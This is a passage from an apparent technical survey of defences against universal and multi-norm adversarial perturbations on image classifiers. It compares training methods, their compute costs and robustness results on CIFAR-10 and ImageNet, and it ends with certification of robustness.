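| Universal, one backward pass | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The alternating method gives the highest accuracy against universal perturbations. The lower-compute version only matches PGD training under attack, but its clean accuracy is six points higher and it needs about an eighth of the computation per batch.

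PGD training loses the least accuracy under attack, just over one point, compared with 1.7 points for the alternating method and 7.4 for the low-compute method. Nearly all of the PGD network's errors under attack also occur on clean images. An operator who expects most images to be clean has a good reason to prefer the alternating method.

The row for one sign step is a fair comparison for the alternating method because both need two passes per batch. Sharing one δ across all images and keeping it between batches raised universal accuracy from 51.0% to 91.8%.

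When Shafahi and colleagues attacked the alternating network using the older DeepFool-based solver, its accuracy was 93.29%, almost the same as on clean images. Testing with that solver alone would have suggested that the attack had little or no effect.

### Can one perturbation keep up with changing weights?

Mummadi and colleagues noted that updating one perturbation alongside the network's weights avoids computing a new one for every batch, but they questioned whether small updates would let the perturbation keep up with the weights. If it lagged, the network would learn to resist old perturbations but remain vulnerable to new ones, roughly as happened with stored perturbations in 2017.

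The CIFAR-10 results largely remove the doubt for the sign rule at radius 8. The network kept 91.8% accuracy against an attack computed from scratch after training, and it would have done much worse if it had only learned to ignore its past perturbations. The increments are also not small, since two batches are enough to reverse δ completely.

Other results suggest that the doubt was reasonable. The plain gradient rule changes δ slowly and gave weaker networks. In the version that uses less compute, δ lags the weights by a single update, which appears to lower universal accuracy by 5.7 points. Each figure comes from one network, so some of the difference may be chance, but the gap is larger on ImageNet.

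No experiment has compared running and shared perturbations on the same network under the same attack. The two groups used different measures of robustness and different architectures, so the published results don't show which method gives the more robust network.

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues used an l-infinity radius of 10 and the usual 90 passes over the training data. They could not include a PGD-trained network, because no per-input defence at the time could withstand perturbations that large on ImageNet. They trained AlexNet, a small network from 2012, in three ways. The table gives the share of images for which the network's first choice was correct.

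| Training of AlexNet | Clean accuracy | Universal accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% | 7% |
| Universal, alternating | 49.5% | 42.0% | 85% |
| Universal, one backward pass | 48.4% | 28.3% | 58% |

The protection is substantial, but the alternating method lowers clean accuracy by 6.9 points and the method that needs less compute lowers it by 8.0. On CIFAR-10, both lowered it by only 1.7 points. AlexNet has little spare capacity for a 1,000-class task, which may explain part of the difference. The radius is also slightly larger than on CIFAR-10.

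The faster version also falls further behind here, with universal accuracy 13.7 points lower than the alternating method's. It takes half as many passes, so it could be trained for twice as long with the same amount of compute. Shafahi and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is uncertain whether the faster version is better when compute is fixed.

Shafahi and colleagues also trained a much larger network, ResNet-101, with universal perturbations. In the conference version of their paper, they report 74.43% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.23% for an ordinary ResNet-101. This is the best ImageNet result for the method, and it suggests that larger networks can resist universal perturbations while losing much less clean accuracy than AlexNet. But they give no clean accuracy for either ResNet-101, so the size of the loss is unknown.

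### One perturbation for each class

A single running δ may prepare the network better for some classes than for others. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, computed a universal perturbation of radius 8 for an undefended ResNet-18 and measured its effect on each CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy fell in every class except "bird", probably because a universal perturbation contains features of one class and pushes predictions towards it, so images that already belong to that class are still classified correctly.

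When Benz and colleagues instead computed a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to around 10% or below in all ten classes. A real attacker would need to know the true class of each image to choose the right perturbation, but a defender can use these perturbations in training because the training images are labelled.

Class-wise training keeps one running perturbation per class. It adds the perturbation for the true class to each training image, and one backward pass gives the gradients for the weights and all the perturbations. After the update, the algorithm clips each perturbation to the l-infinity ball.

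Using one perturbation per class also slightly strengthens the theoretical case for the method. By the same argument as for shared training, the class-wise risk lies between the universal risk and the per-input risk. Class-wise training is in effect shared training with inputs grouped by label, except that the perturbations persist from batch to batch. As before, the bound is useful only if the running perturbations are close to the worst ones for their classes.

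Benz and colleagues compared this with universal adversarial training, which they implemented themselves because Shafahi and colleagues had not released their code. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by universal accuracy. WRN-28-10 and WRN-50 are wide residual networks, and ImageNet-10 consists of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The radius is 8 throughout.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Seven-step PGD | One running perturbation | One per class |
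|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9 / 20.9 | 83.8 / 82.6 | 93.7 / 88.5 | 93.6 / 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 96.2 / 20.2 | 86.8 / 86.1 | 94.4 / 89.8 | 94.9 / 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.5 / 6.6 | 56.2 / 54.7 | 69.7 / 66.8 | 70.3 / 68.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 81.9 / 5.4 | 60.5 / 59.8 | 76.0 / 71.8 | 77.1 / 74.0 |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | 92.8 / 49.0 | – | 89.8 / 80.2 | 89.2 / 85.0 |
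| ImageNet-10, WRN-50 | 97.6 / 49.6 | – | 89.0 / 81.3 | 91.0 / 90.4 |

Class-wise training raised the universal accuracy of WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 94.8%. The gain is 3 points when measured against the 91.8% that Shafahi and colleagues had published for a similar network. Class-wise training raised universal accuracy in all six comparisons and clean accuracy in four. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the improvement was greatest in the classes that had been weakest under attack, such as "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog".

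The gains on CIFAR-100 are smaller, at 1.4 and 2.2 points. This may be because each class's perturbation is trained on fewer images. In a batch of 128, each perturbation gets about 13 images when there are ten classes, but only one or two when there are 100. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, most perturbations would get none in a typical batch and would be out of date by the time their class came up again. Benz and colleagues tested the method on only ten ImageNet classes, not the full dataset.

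Giving each training image its own perturbation could also let a network take a shortcut by learning to predict the class from the perturbation. The high accuracy on clean images shows that these networks do not depend on this shortcut.

### How far to trust a drop of 0.1 points

Under attack, the class-wise WRN-28-10's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 94.8%, a net loss of about ten of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Benz and colleagues call the network almost immune to universal perturbations, but there are several reasons to think the attack was too weak to support that claim.

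They give the attack's settings, 2,000 iterations of Adam, only for the first experiment on an undefended network. For the defended networks, they do not state the number of iterations or mention random restarts, different step sizes or a choice between several solvers. An attacker who wants to break a defended network would try all of these and keep the strongest result. This kind of search greatly changed the measured accuracy in Metzen and colleagues' patch experiments.

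The undefended networks also had suspiciously high accuracy under attack. WRN-28-10 kept 20.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Shafahi and colleagues had reduced a similar network to 9.2% at the same radius. On ImageNet-10, undefended networks still classified about half of the perturbed images correctly. Ten classes are easier to distinguish than 1,000, but the attack was still only a mild test of the defended networks.

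Perturbations computed separately for each class are at least as strong as a universal one, so high accuracy under a fresh set of them would have been good evidence for the claim. Benz and colleagues computed such a set for a defended ResNet-18 to show what the patterns look like, but they do not report its effect on accuracy.

Later attacks are stronger than the ones either group used. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) describes one that combines the gradients from many small batches into each step and reaches an average fooling ratio of 95.95%. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* tests its defence against this attack. It cites both universal and class-wise training but includes neither in its main comparisons.

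The ranking of the methods is more believable than the 0.1-point figure, because both kinds of network faced the same attack and the class-wise version did better on two architectures and three datasets. Class-wise training may still make networks harder for this particular solver to attack without making them equally robust to other solvers.

### Counting passes through the network

The cost of each method is easiest to compare in forward-backward passes per batch.

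| Training method | Passes per batch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 |
| Universal, one backward pass | 1 |
| Class-wise, one backward pass | 1 |
| Universal, alternating | 2 |
| Per-input or shared, with K attack steps | K + 1 |

Seven-step PGD training takes eight passes, four times as many as the alternating method, which agrees with Shafahi and colleagues' own estimate. In Wong and colleagues' timings of per-input methods, running time was nearly proportional to the number of passes: 13.08 seconds per epoch for free training (one pass), 25.36 for one-step training (two passes) and 104.94 for seven-step PGD (eight passes).

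Benz and colleagues justify building on the running perturbation partly by its speed, stating that shared training is 20 times slower than normal training. The number of passes does not support that figure. A factor of 20 would require 19 attack steps, but Mummadi and colleagues used four on CIFAR-10 and five on their ImageNet subset, so shared training takes five or six times as many passes as normal training.

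Benz and colleagues do not explain where the number comes from. It may be a mix-up, because Mummadi and colleagues found that fictitious play took about 20 times as long per epoch as shared training.

Total compute also depends on the number of epochs, which differs between methods. Mummadi and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinarily trained network for 65 epochs on CIFAR-10. At five passes per batch, this is equivalent to 325 ordinary epochs, plus the original training. The alternating method ran for about 205 epochs at two passes per batch, equivalent to about 410. Shared training therefore does not clearly need more compute than the alternating method, especially for an operator who already has a trained network. The lower-compute version of universal training needs the least, at about 205.

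A method with shorter epochs can still take longer overall. In Wong and colleagues' tests, free training needed 80 epochs to reach 45% accuracy against PGD attacks, while PGD training needed 10, so both took about 17 minutes. One-step training took twice as long per epoch as free training but finished in about six minutes.

### Little protection against per-input attacks

A network with a low universal risk can still have a high per-input risk, and in practice these networks resist per-input attacks poorly. Shafahi and colleagues attacked them on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD, computed separately for each image. The network trained with the sign rule kept 17.21% accuracy, and the one trained with Adam kept 2.57%. A network trained with seven-step PGD kept 45.8%.

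The two universally trained networks have almost the same accuracy under universal attack, 91.8% and 91.6%, so universal accuracy is a poor guide to per-input robustness. Their difference in per-input robustness probably comes from the size and variety of the steps. Full sign steps changed the network's accuracy more at each update than Adam's steps did, and a δ that keeps jumping between corners of the ball exposes the network to more directions.

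Shafahi and colleagues point out that 17.21% accuracy against PGD is still better than the 0.00% for per-input training with one sign step, which takes the same amount of computation. The comparison is fair, but the baseline is weak. The per-input network had 95.2% accuracy against the one-step attack it was trained on, which was higher than its accuracy on clean images. The PGD attack also had only 20 steps, so the universally trained network's true accuracy against per-input attacks may be below 17.21%.

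Universal training offers more protection against an attacker who cannot see the weights and must compute per-input perturbations on a different network. The universally trained network kept at least 90% accuracy when the perturbations came from an ordinary network or one trained on one-step per-input perturbations, and 70.4% when they came from a PGD-trained network.

Perturbations computed on the universally trained network transferred unusually well. They lowered an undefended network's accuracy to 22.0%, whereas perturbations from the PGD-trained network left it at 77.4%. An attacker without access to the target's weights could therefore benefit from training a substitute network against universal perturbations and computing perturbations on it.

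## Extending the defence to l1, l2 and l-infinity together (2019 to 2026)

Shafahi and colleagues formulated universal adversarial training for any l_p ball. Their algorithm adds ε·sign(gradient) to the perturbation δ and projects the result onto the chosen ball. They tested it only on the l-infinity ball, where the sign step is the direction of steepest ascent. It is not the steepest step for l1 or l2, and projecting afterwards does not correct this.

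### A sign step in the wrong ball

In the two-image example, the average gradient is (2, −0.5). From δ = 0 with a radius of 0.1, the sign step is (0.1, −0.1), which lies outside both the l1 and l2 balls.

| Ball of radius 0.1 | Sign step after projection | Gain | Steepest step | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | (0.071, −0.071) | 0.177 | (0.097, −0.024) | 0.206 |
| l1 | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.125 | (0.1, 0) | 0.2 |

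The projected sign step achieves 14% less than the maximum gain under l2 and 38% less under l1. The l1 shortfall grows with the number of pixels. Under l1, projection gives every entry an equal share of the budget, so the gain is ε times the average |gᵢ|, whereas the steepest step gives a gain of ε times the largest |gᵢ|. If the 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image followed a normal distribution, the projected sign step would achieve about 80% of the maximum gain under l2 but only about a fifth under l1.

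A worse problem is that, at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, a defender who ran the algorithm with an l1 ball would start by training on perturbations that an l-infinity defence already covers. Spread evenly over all the values in an image, the l1 budget changes each one by only about 1/255 and the l2 budget by about 2.3/255, both well inside the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. The large changes to a few pixels that distinguish the l1 ball would appear slowly, if at all.

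The remedy is to apply each norm's own steepest step to the average gradient. This is simple for l2, but l1 needs a substitute for the exact step.

### Spreading the l1 step over many pixels

The exact l1 step changes one entry at a time. On CIFAR-10, a step of length 1 would move one value across its whole range, which is too far to predict the effect reliably from the gradient at the starting point. Tramèr and Boneh's l1 attack, Sparse l1 Descent (SLIDE), instead spreads the step equally over all entries whose gradients are above a chosen percentile.

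At the 99th percentile, a step of length 1 moves about 31 values by 0.03 each. To first order, this raises the loss less than the exact step does, because the increase depends on the average of the 31 largest |gᵢ| instead of the single largest. In practice, SLIDE beat both the exact step and another l1 attack based on the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method. It was also competitive with EAD, an optimisation attack that needs more computation.

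A universal version would use the batch's average gradient. Its step length would also need care, because universal adversarial training moves δ by the full radius on every batch. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so a step of length 12 must be spread over at least 12 entries to have its full effect.

### Can one network resist both l1 and l-infinity?

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some problems no classifier can resist perturbations under both norms. In their example, the label is either +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals the label with probability p₀ and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. A single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the sum of all d can predict it well.

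A classifier that reads only x₀ withstands every l-infinity perturbation smaller than 1, but an l1 attacker can defeat it by putting the whole perturbation on x₀. If a classifier instead adds up the weak features, an l1 attacker needs a perturbation with l1 norm on the order of √d, but an l-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η and reverse its mean. The theorem shows that with an l-infinity radius of 2η and an l1 radius of 2, every classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, so none does better than always guessing the same class.

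To see why, suppose the l-infinity attacker takes an image of class +1 and shifts its weak features until they look like those of class −1. The l1 attacker takes an image of class −1 and reverses the sign of x₀. The two altered images have the same distribution, so any label that is right for one is wrong for the other.

Both attackers in this argument choose their vector after seeing the input, which a universal attacker cannot do. For the classifier that reads only x₀, with p₀ = 0.95 and equally common classes, a universal l-infinity perturbation of radius 2η (below 1) leaves the error at 5%. A universal l1 perturbation that subtracts 2 from x₀ makes the classifier assign every input to class −1, which raises the error to 50%. The average is 27.5%, well below the theorem's 50%. The trade-off may therefore be milder for universal attacks, though the l1 error is still high.

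On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh measured a smaller per-input trade-off, using radii of 4/255 for l-infinity and 2,000/255 (about 7.8) for l1. A network trained only on l-infinity kept 71.0% accuracy against l-infinity attacks and 16.4% against l1 attacks. One trained only on l1 kept 53.4% against l-infinity and 66.2% against l1. A single network that matched each of these on its own norm would keep 66.2% against an attacker free to use either norm, if its errors under the two attacks overlapped as much as possible. The best network reached 61.1%.

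### Averaging, choosing the worst norm, and multi steepest descent

That network came from one of two training methods that Tramèr and Boneh proposed. Both run a separate attack for each norm on every image. The average method trains on all the resulting perturbations, while the worst-norm method trains only on the one with the highest loss. Worst-norm training matches an attacker who can choose any perturbation in the union of the balls (the vectors that lie in at least one of them). The computation for both methods grows in proportion to the number of norms.

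Maini and colleagues combine the norms within a single attack, called multi steepest descent (MSD). For each image it does the following:

1. Start with a perturbation of zero and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. From the current perturbation, take the steepest step under each norm and project each result onto that norm's ball. This gives three candidates.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss.
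4. Recompute the gradient and repeat from step 2.

The perturbation can move from one ball to another during the attack, so an l1 step can build on progress made by an l-infinity step. This is not possible when the attacks are run separately.

Maini and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used radii of 0.3 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1 on MNIST, and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images under per-input attacks. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in every norm.

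| Dataset | Training | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity only | 99.1% | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| MNIST | Average | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MNIST | Worst norm | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| MNIST | MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
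| CIFAR-10 | Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst norm | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD had the best union accuracy on both datasets, but the ranking of the two simpler methods differed between them. The simpler methods also needed more adjustment. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues trained them with an l1 radius of 12 instead of 10 and stopped worst-norm training after four epochs, because further training favoured l-infinity. On CIFAR-10 they cut the l2 training radius to 0.3. In a search over MNIST settings, only 10% of worst-norm runs passed 40% union accuracy, while about 40% of MSD runs passed 50%.

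Much of the difficulty on MNIST comes from gradient masking. Most MNIST pixels are black, and Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained against l-infinity attacks learn filters that output zero until a pixel rises above the training radius. An l-infinity attack cannot raise a black pixel that far. An l1 attack can, but the filter is flat below the threshold, so the gradient is zero even when a larger change would help the attack. Maini and colleagues' l-infinity network kept 61.8% accuracy against l1 PGD but only 5.3% against the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. Averaging gradients over many images would not help a universal attacker here, because the gradients being averaged are all zero.

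MSD requires a lot of computation. It used 100 iterations on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, whereas ordinary PGD training needs only seven to ten. Each MSD iteration computes a gradient and compares three candidates. The other two methods took 140 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10 in the same experiments (40 for l-infinity and 50 each for l1 and l2), so MSD used less computation than the methods it outperformed.

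### Cheaper methods and a retest

Croce and Hein's extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) drops the l2 attack and runs either an l1 or an l-infinity attack on each training batch. It needs as little as a third of the computation of other multi-norm methods. For full training, simply alternating between the two attacks works. For quick fine-tuning, E-AT chooses the attack at random, with a higher probability for the norm that has recently caused more errors. One epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet or three on CIFAR-10 can turn a network that resists one norm into one that resists all three.

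The geometry explains why l2 robustness follows. Some l2 perturbations lie outside both of the other balls, but for a linear loss that does not matter. For any gradient g on CIFAR-10,

0.61 · ‖g‖₂ ≤ the larger of 12 · max|gᵢ| and (8/255) · Σ|gᵢ|

The left side is the most an l2 attacker of radius 0.61 can gain, and the right side is what the better of the l1 and l-infinity attackers gains. The l2 radius in these experiments is only 0.5. The inequality also holds for an average gradient, so it covers universal attacks wherever the loss is close to linear.

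Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022), in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, reduce the attack to a single step per batch. Their method, NCAT, alternates between l1 and l-infinity at a fixed frequency. A variant, NCAT+, penalises changes in the network's output more strongly. They used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, to compare NCAT with the earlier methods, and took most of the results for those methods from networks that Croce and Hein had retrained. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

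| Training | Attack steps | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30 | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| Worst norm | 30 | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| MSD | 50 | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 10 | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| NCAT | 1 | 80.3% | 46.0% | 67.0% | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| NCAT+ | 1 | 77.5% | 46.1% | 65.7% | 48.4% | 43.7% |

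In this comparison MSD has no advantage over worst-norm training, although it led by 12 points in the original paper. Worst-norm training gained nine points from better training, so the original gap was probably due to how hard worst-norm training is to tune. MSD's reliability is still a reason to use it, but a defender who can tune worst-norm training, the simpler method, loses no accuracy by choosing it.

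NCAT comes within 1.4 points of the best union accuracy. The gap widens to 2.8 points on the larger WideResNet-28-10, where NCAT reaches 44.6% and worst-norm training 47.4%. Counting attack steps slightly understates NCAT's computation, because each weight update processes both the clean and the perturbed images.

Other researchers start from ordinary l-infinity training. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) report that existing multi-norm methods need up to ten times as much computation as l-infinity training. They added a technique based on shaped noise to four l-infinity methods, which raised union accuracy by 14 to 20 points on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 while preserving the methods' efficiency. The technique relies on the fact that l-infinity training flattens the decision boundary. Shared curvature makes short universal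 perturbations possible, so this flattening could also help against them, but that is a conjecture. *RAMP* (2024) still described it as unclear how to make a network more robust to several kinds of perturbation at once.

Even a network with perfect robustness to the union would be vulnerable to attacks that mix norms within one image, for example by changing a few pixels a lot and all the others slightly. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed l1 and l-infinity while scaling both budgets down to compensate, the accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%. In *Multiple Perturbation Attack*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) choose a norm for each pixel separately and give each group of pixels its norm's full budget. They report more damage to multi-norm defences, including MSD, than from any single-norm attack. However, their perturbations can be larger than any in the union,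 so the result reflects the choice of limit more than the quality of the training.

### Sudden collapse in single-step l1 training

Single-step training takes little compute but can fail abruptly, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the one-step attack but can lose its robustness to stronger attacks within one epoch. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* traces this to sharp local curvature in the loss, which makes the gradient at the starting point a poor predictor of the loss elsewhere in the ball. Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters.

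The problem is worse under l1. Sriramanan and colleagues cite Croce and Hein's observation that l1 training can collapse even with ten SLIDE steps per image. When they ran a standard single-step method under l1 themselves, accuracy under attack stayed high on the training images but fell almost to zero on validation images. Raising the radius gradually from 0 to 12 only delayed the failure.

NCAT avoids collapse by combining the gradual radius with a nuclear-norm penalty in the loss. For a batch of M images and N classes, the changes in the network's outputs under attack form an M-by-N matrix. The attack maximises cross-entropy plus λ times the nuclear norm of this matrix, which is the sum of its singular values. Training then lowers cross-entropy on the clean images plus the same penalty. The nuclear norm is larger when the images' outputs change in different directions, so the attack produces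 more varied perturbations. Training collapsed when either the penalty or the gradual radius was used alone, but stayed stable with both.

Sriramanan and colleagues also replaced the exact l1 step. They sorted the entries by the size of their gradients and pushed each in turn to the end of its pixel range until the l1 budget was used up. When they trained on l1 alone, the network had 55.9% accuracy under l1 attack, compared with 59.5% for a network trained with a ten-step method. Its union accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 22.1% for the ten-step network.

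Sriramanan and colleagues checked for gradient masking with the Square attack, which uses no gradients. The multi-norm NCAT network kept 60.1% accuracy against it under l1 and 53.8% under l-infinity. Both figures are higher than under AutoAttack, whereas a network with gradient masking would usually have lower accuracy against Square.

More recent work on fast training shows that one successful run of a single-step method is weak evidence that the next will succeed. *SORA* (2026) found that the nuclear-norm method behind NCAT collapses on datasets with more classes at its usual setting of λ = 4, and had to lower λ to 1. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), training with a plain sign step collapsed on one of three random seeds and reached 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack on the other two. Replacing the sign step with a step for a finite p, which moves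 entries with larger gradients further, gave 49.62% but took 1.42 times as much computation. These tests measured l-infinity robustness, so they provide little direct evidence about l1.

The nuclear norm penalty may work less well against universal attacks. If two images' outputs each change by length 1, the norm is 2 when the changes are perpendicular and 1.41 when they point the same way. Universal perturbations tend to push many images towards the same label, and the penalty is smaller for changes in the same direction.

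### What per-input results imply for universal attacks

All these multi-norm methods defend against per-input attacks. A network's universal accuracy over the union of balls is still at least as high as its true per-input accuracy, because the ordering of the risks holds for any set of allowed perturbations. The 43.9% for MSD is not a guaranteed minimum, since a stronger attack might lower it, but it is more credible than most figures in the literature on universal perturbations because it was measured with AutoAttack.

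The universal attacker is also at a disadvantage when choosing between norms. Take the two images with gradients (3, 1) and (1, −2), an l-infinity radius of 0.1 and an l1 radius of 0.14. The first-order gains are:

| Gradient | l-infinity step | l1 step | Stronger norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1: (3, 1) | 0.40 | 0.42 | l1 |
| Image 2: (1, −2) | 0.30 | 0.28 | l-infinity |
| Average: (2, −0.5) | 0.25 | 0.28 | l1 |

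A per-input attacker uses l1 on the first image and l-infinity on the second, and gains 0.36 on average. A universal attacker must use one vector for both and gains at most 0.28. Universal accuracy over the union is therefore the lowest of the three single-norm universal accuracies, whereas per-input accuracy over the union can be lower than all three single-norm per-input accuracies.

Defenders concerned only with universal attacks give up a lot of clean accuracy if they use per-input protection. On CIFAR-10, the MSD network has 81.1% clean accuracy, while Benz and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with one running l-infinity perturbation, kept 93.7%. Adding l1 and l2 accounts for only about two points of this 12.6-point difference, because Maini and colleagues' network trained on l-infinity alone had 83.3% clean accuracy. Protection against per-input attacks accounts for most of the rest,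 though differences in training may contribute.

### A shared-perturbation version

The obvious next step is to combine the running perturbation, which takes little compute, with the steps for several norms. The version below is derived from the published methods, but none of the papers on universal or multi-norm training described above tests it.

The defender keeps two running perturbations, δ₁ in the l1 ball and δ∞ in the l-infinity ball. For each batch:

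1. Choose one of the two norms, either in alternation or with a higher probability for the one that has recently caused more errors.
2. Add that norm's perturbation to every image, and update the weights.
3. Compute the average gradient with the new weights. Update δ∞ with a sign step or δ₁ with a SLIDE step, and project it onto its own ball.

This takes two passes per batch, the same as universal adversarial training with one norm, but each perturbation gets half as many updates. If the loss is nearly linear, l2 robustness should follow from the inequality above. A cautious defender could add a third perturbation for l2.

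Using a single δ and letting MSD choose the norm would work badly here. If δ has moved twelve pixel values by 1 and MSD then picks the l-infinity candidate, projection would cut each change to 0.03 and erase nearly all the l1 progress. Per-input MSD can recover over the dozens of iterations in each attack, but a running perturbation gets only one step per batch.

MSD fits better with the shared training of Mummadi and colleagues, who compute a new perturbation for each group of images. The defender would run MSD on the group's average loss and choose one norm for the whole group. The inequality between group sizes also holds for a union of balls, so with a strong inner attack this training would lower an upper bound on the universal risk. It would need far more computation than two passes.

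The main risk in the running version is the collapse seen in single-step l1 training. Under l-infinity, carrying the perturbation over between batches helped per-input training avoid collapse, but l1 training has collapsed even with ten steps. Regularly testing the model against a universal l1 attack, started from scratch and run for many steps, would show whether δ₁ had stopped being an effective attack.

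### Penalising sensitivity instead of simulating an attack

Jacobian regularisation uses no perturbations during training, so it does not require choosing a step. It penalises the size of the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of derivatives used in Khrulkov and Oseledets's attack, but computed here at the network's output. *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives upper bounds on a universal perturbation's effect from the size of these matrices over the data.

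To first order, δ changes the outputs by Aδ, where A stacks the Jacobians of all the images as in that attack, and

‖Aδ‖₂² = Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)δ‖₂² ≤ ‖δ‖₂² · Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖_F²

where the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Making each image's Jacobian small therefore limits every universal perturbation at once. The defender adds λ times the size of the Jacobian to the usual training loss.

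Computing the full Jacobian would take a backward pass for every class. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a shortcut that Hoffman and colleagues developed. It estimates the Jacobian's Frobenius norm by multiplying the outputs by a random vector of length 1 and taking the gradient of the result. One random vector per training iteration is enough in practice. The penalty still adds computation because training must differentiate through that gradient, but the added computation does not grow with the number of norms.

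One penalty covers all three balls, though not equally well, because the bound depends on the l2 length of δ. With the usual CIFAR-10 radii, that length is at most 0.5 in the l2 ball, 1.74 in the l-infinity ball and, if no value changes by more than 1, 3.46 in the l1 ball. The l1 bound is therefore about seven times as loose as the l2 bound. A tighter l1 bound is 12 times the length of the longest column of A, which suggests penalising the most influential pixel instead of the sum over all pixels.

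The penalty also does not depend on whether images share a weakness. If two images both have gradient (1, 0), a universal perturbation of l2 length 1 can change both outputs by 1. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it can change both by at most 0.71. The sum of squared entries is 2 in both cases. Like per-input adversarial training, Jacobian regularisation may therefore give up some clean accuracy to remove weaknesses that no universal attacker could exploit.

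*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that the penalty made networks up to four times as robust to universal perturbations while maintaining performance on clean images. The tests used LeNet, a small network, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, and all the attacks had l-infinity limits. The result is encouraging for such a simple method, but small greyscale images are much easier to defend than ImageNet photographs, and the protection against l1 and l2 attacks that the bound suggests remains untested. Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues later extended the approach to groups of networks in *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks*, which also targets universal perturbations.

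### No universal defence results under l1

None of the papers on universal defences described so far reports accuracy under a universal l1 attack. The l2 evidence is also limited and comes mainly from the rectifier and feature-regeneration tests.

Nobody has measured the accuracy of the MSD and E-AT networks under universal l1 attack, so the best substitute is their accuracy under per-input l1 attack. Against AutoAttack at radius 12 on CIFAR-10, the retested MSD network kept 49.5% accuracy and the E-AT network 53.6%. Their accuracy under universal l1 attack could be much higher, and should be at least about this high if AutoAttack came close to the worst per-input perturbations.

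Universal l1 attacks may be comparatively weak, because an l1 attacker loses part of the gain when images are sensitive at different pixels, and this loss can grow with the number of images. Pixels that are already white in some images weaken the attack further. But photographs of the same class often have their subject near the centre, so their sensitive pixels may overlap.

A convincing test would run a multi-step universal attack from many starting points, taking SLIDE steps on the average gradient. It would also need a gradient-free attack, because Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained only on l1 kept 69.1% accuracy against l1 PGD but only 8.4% against the gradient-free Pointwise Attack.

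## Proving robustness to every universal perturbation in the ball (2023 to 2026)

Every universal accuracy given so far comes from an attack that may have missed a stronger vector, so it is only an upper limit on the true figure.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that accuracy on a given set of images stays at or above some figure under every δ in the norm ball, including vectors that no attacker has tried. Finding the exact worst case is impractical because the problem is NP-hard (it has no known efficient algorithm), even for one image and a small network. Verifiers, the programs that produce certificates, therefore compute a lower bound, which may be well below the true worst-case accuracy.

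### Two images that cannot fail together

Researchers already had verifiers for per-input perturbations. Certificates from these verifiers also hold against universal perturbations, since a universal attacker is never stronger than a per-input one, but they can greatly underestimate a model's robustness to universal perturbations.

Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1. The classifier mislabels image A when δ is above 0.5 and image B when δ is below −0.5. A per-input verifier checks each image separately and can certify neither, because each is mislabelled for some δ, so its certified accuracy is 0%. But no δ is both above 0.5 and below −0.5, so at least one image is always labelled correctly, and universal accuracy never falls below 50%.

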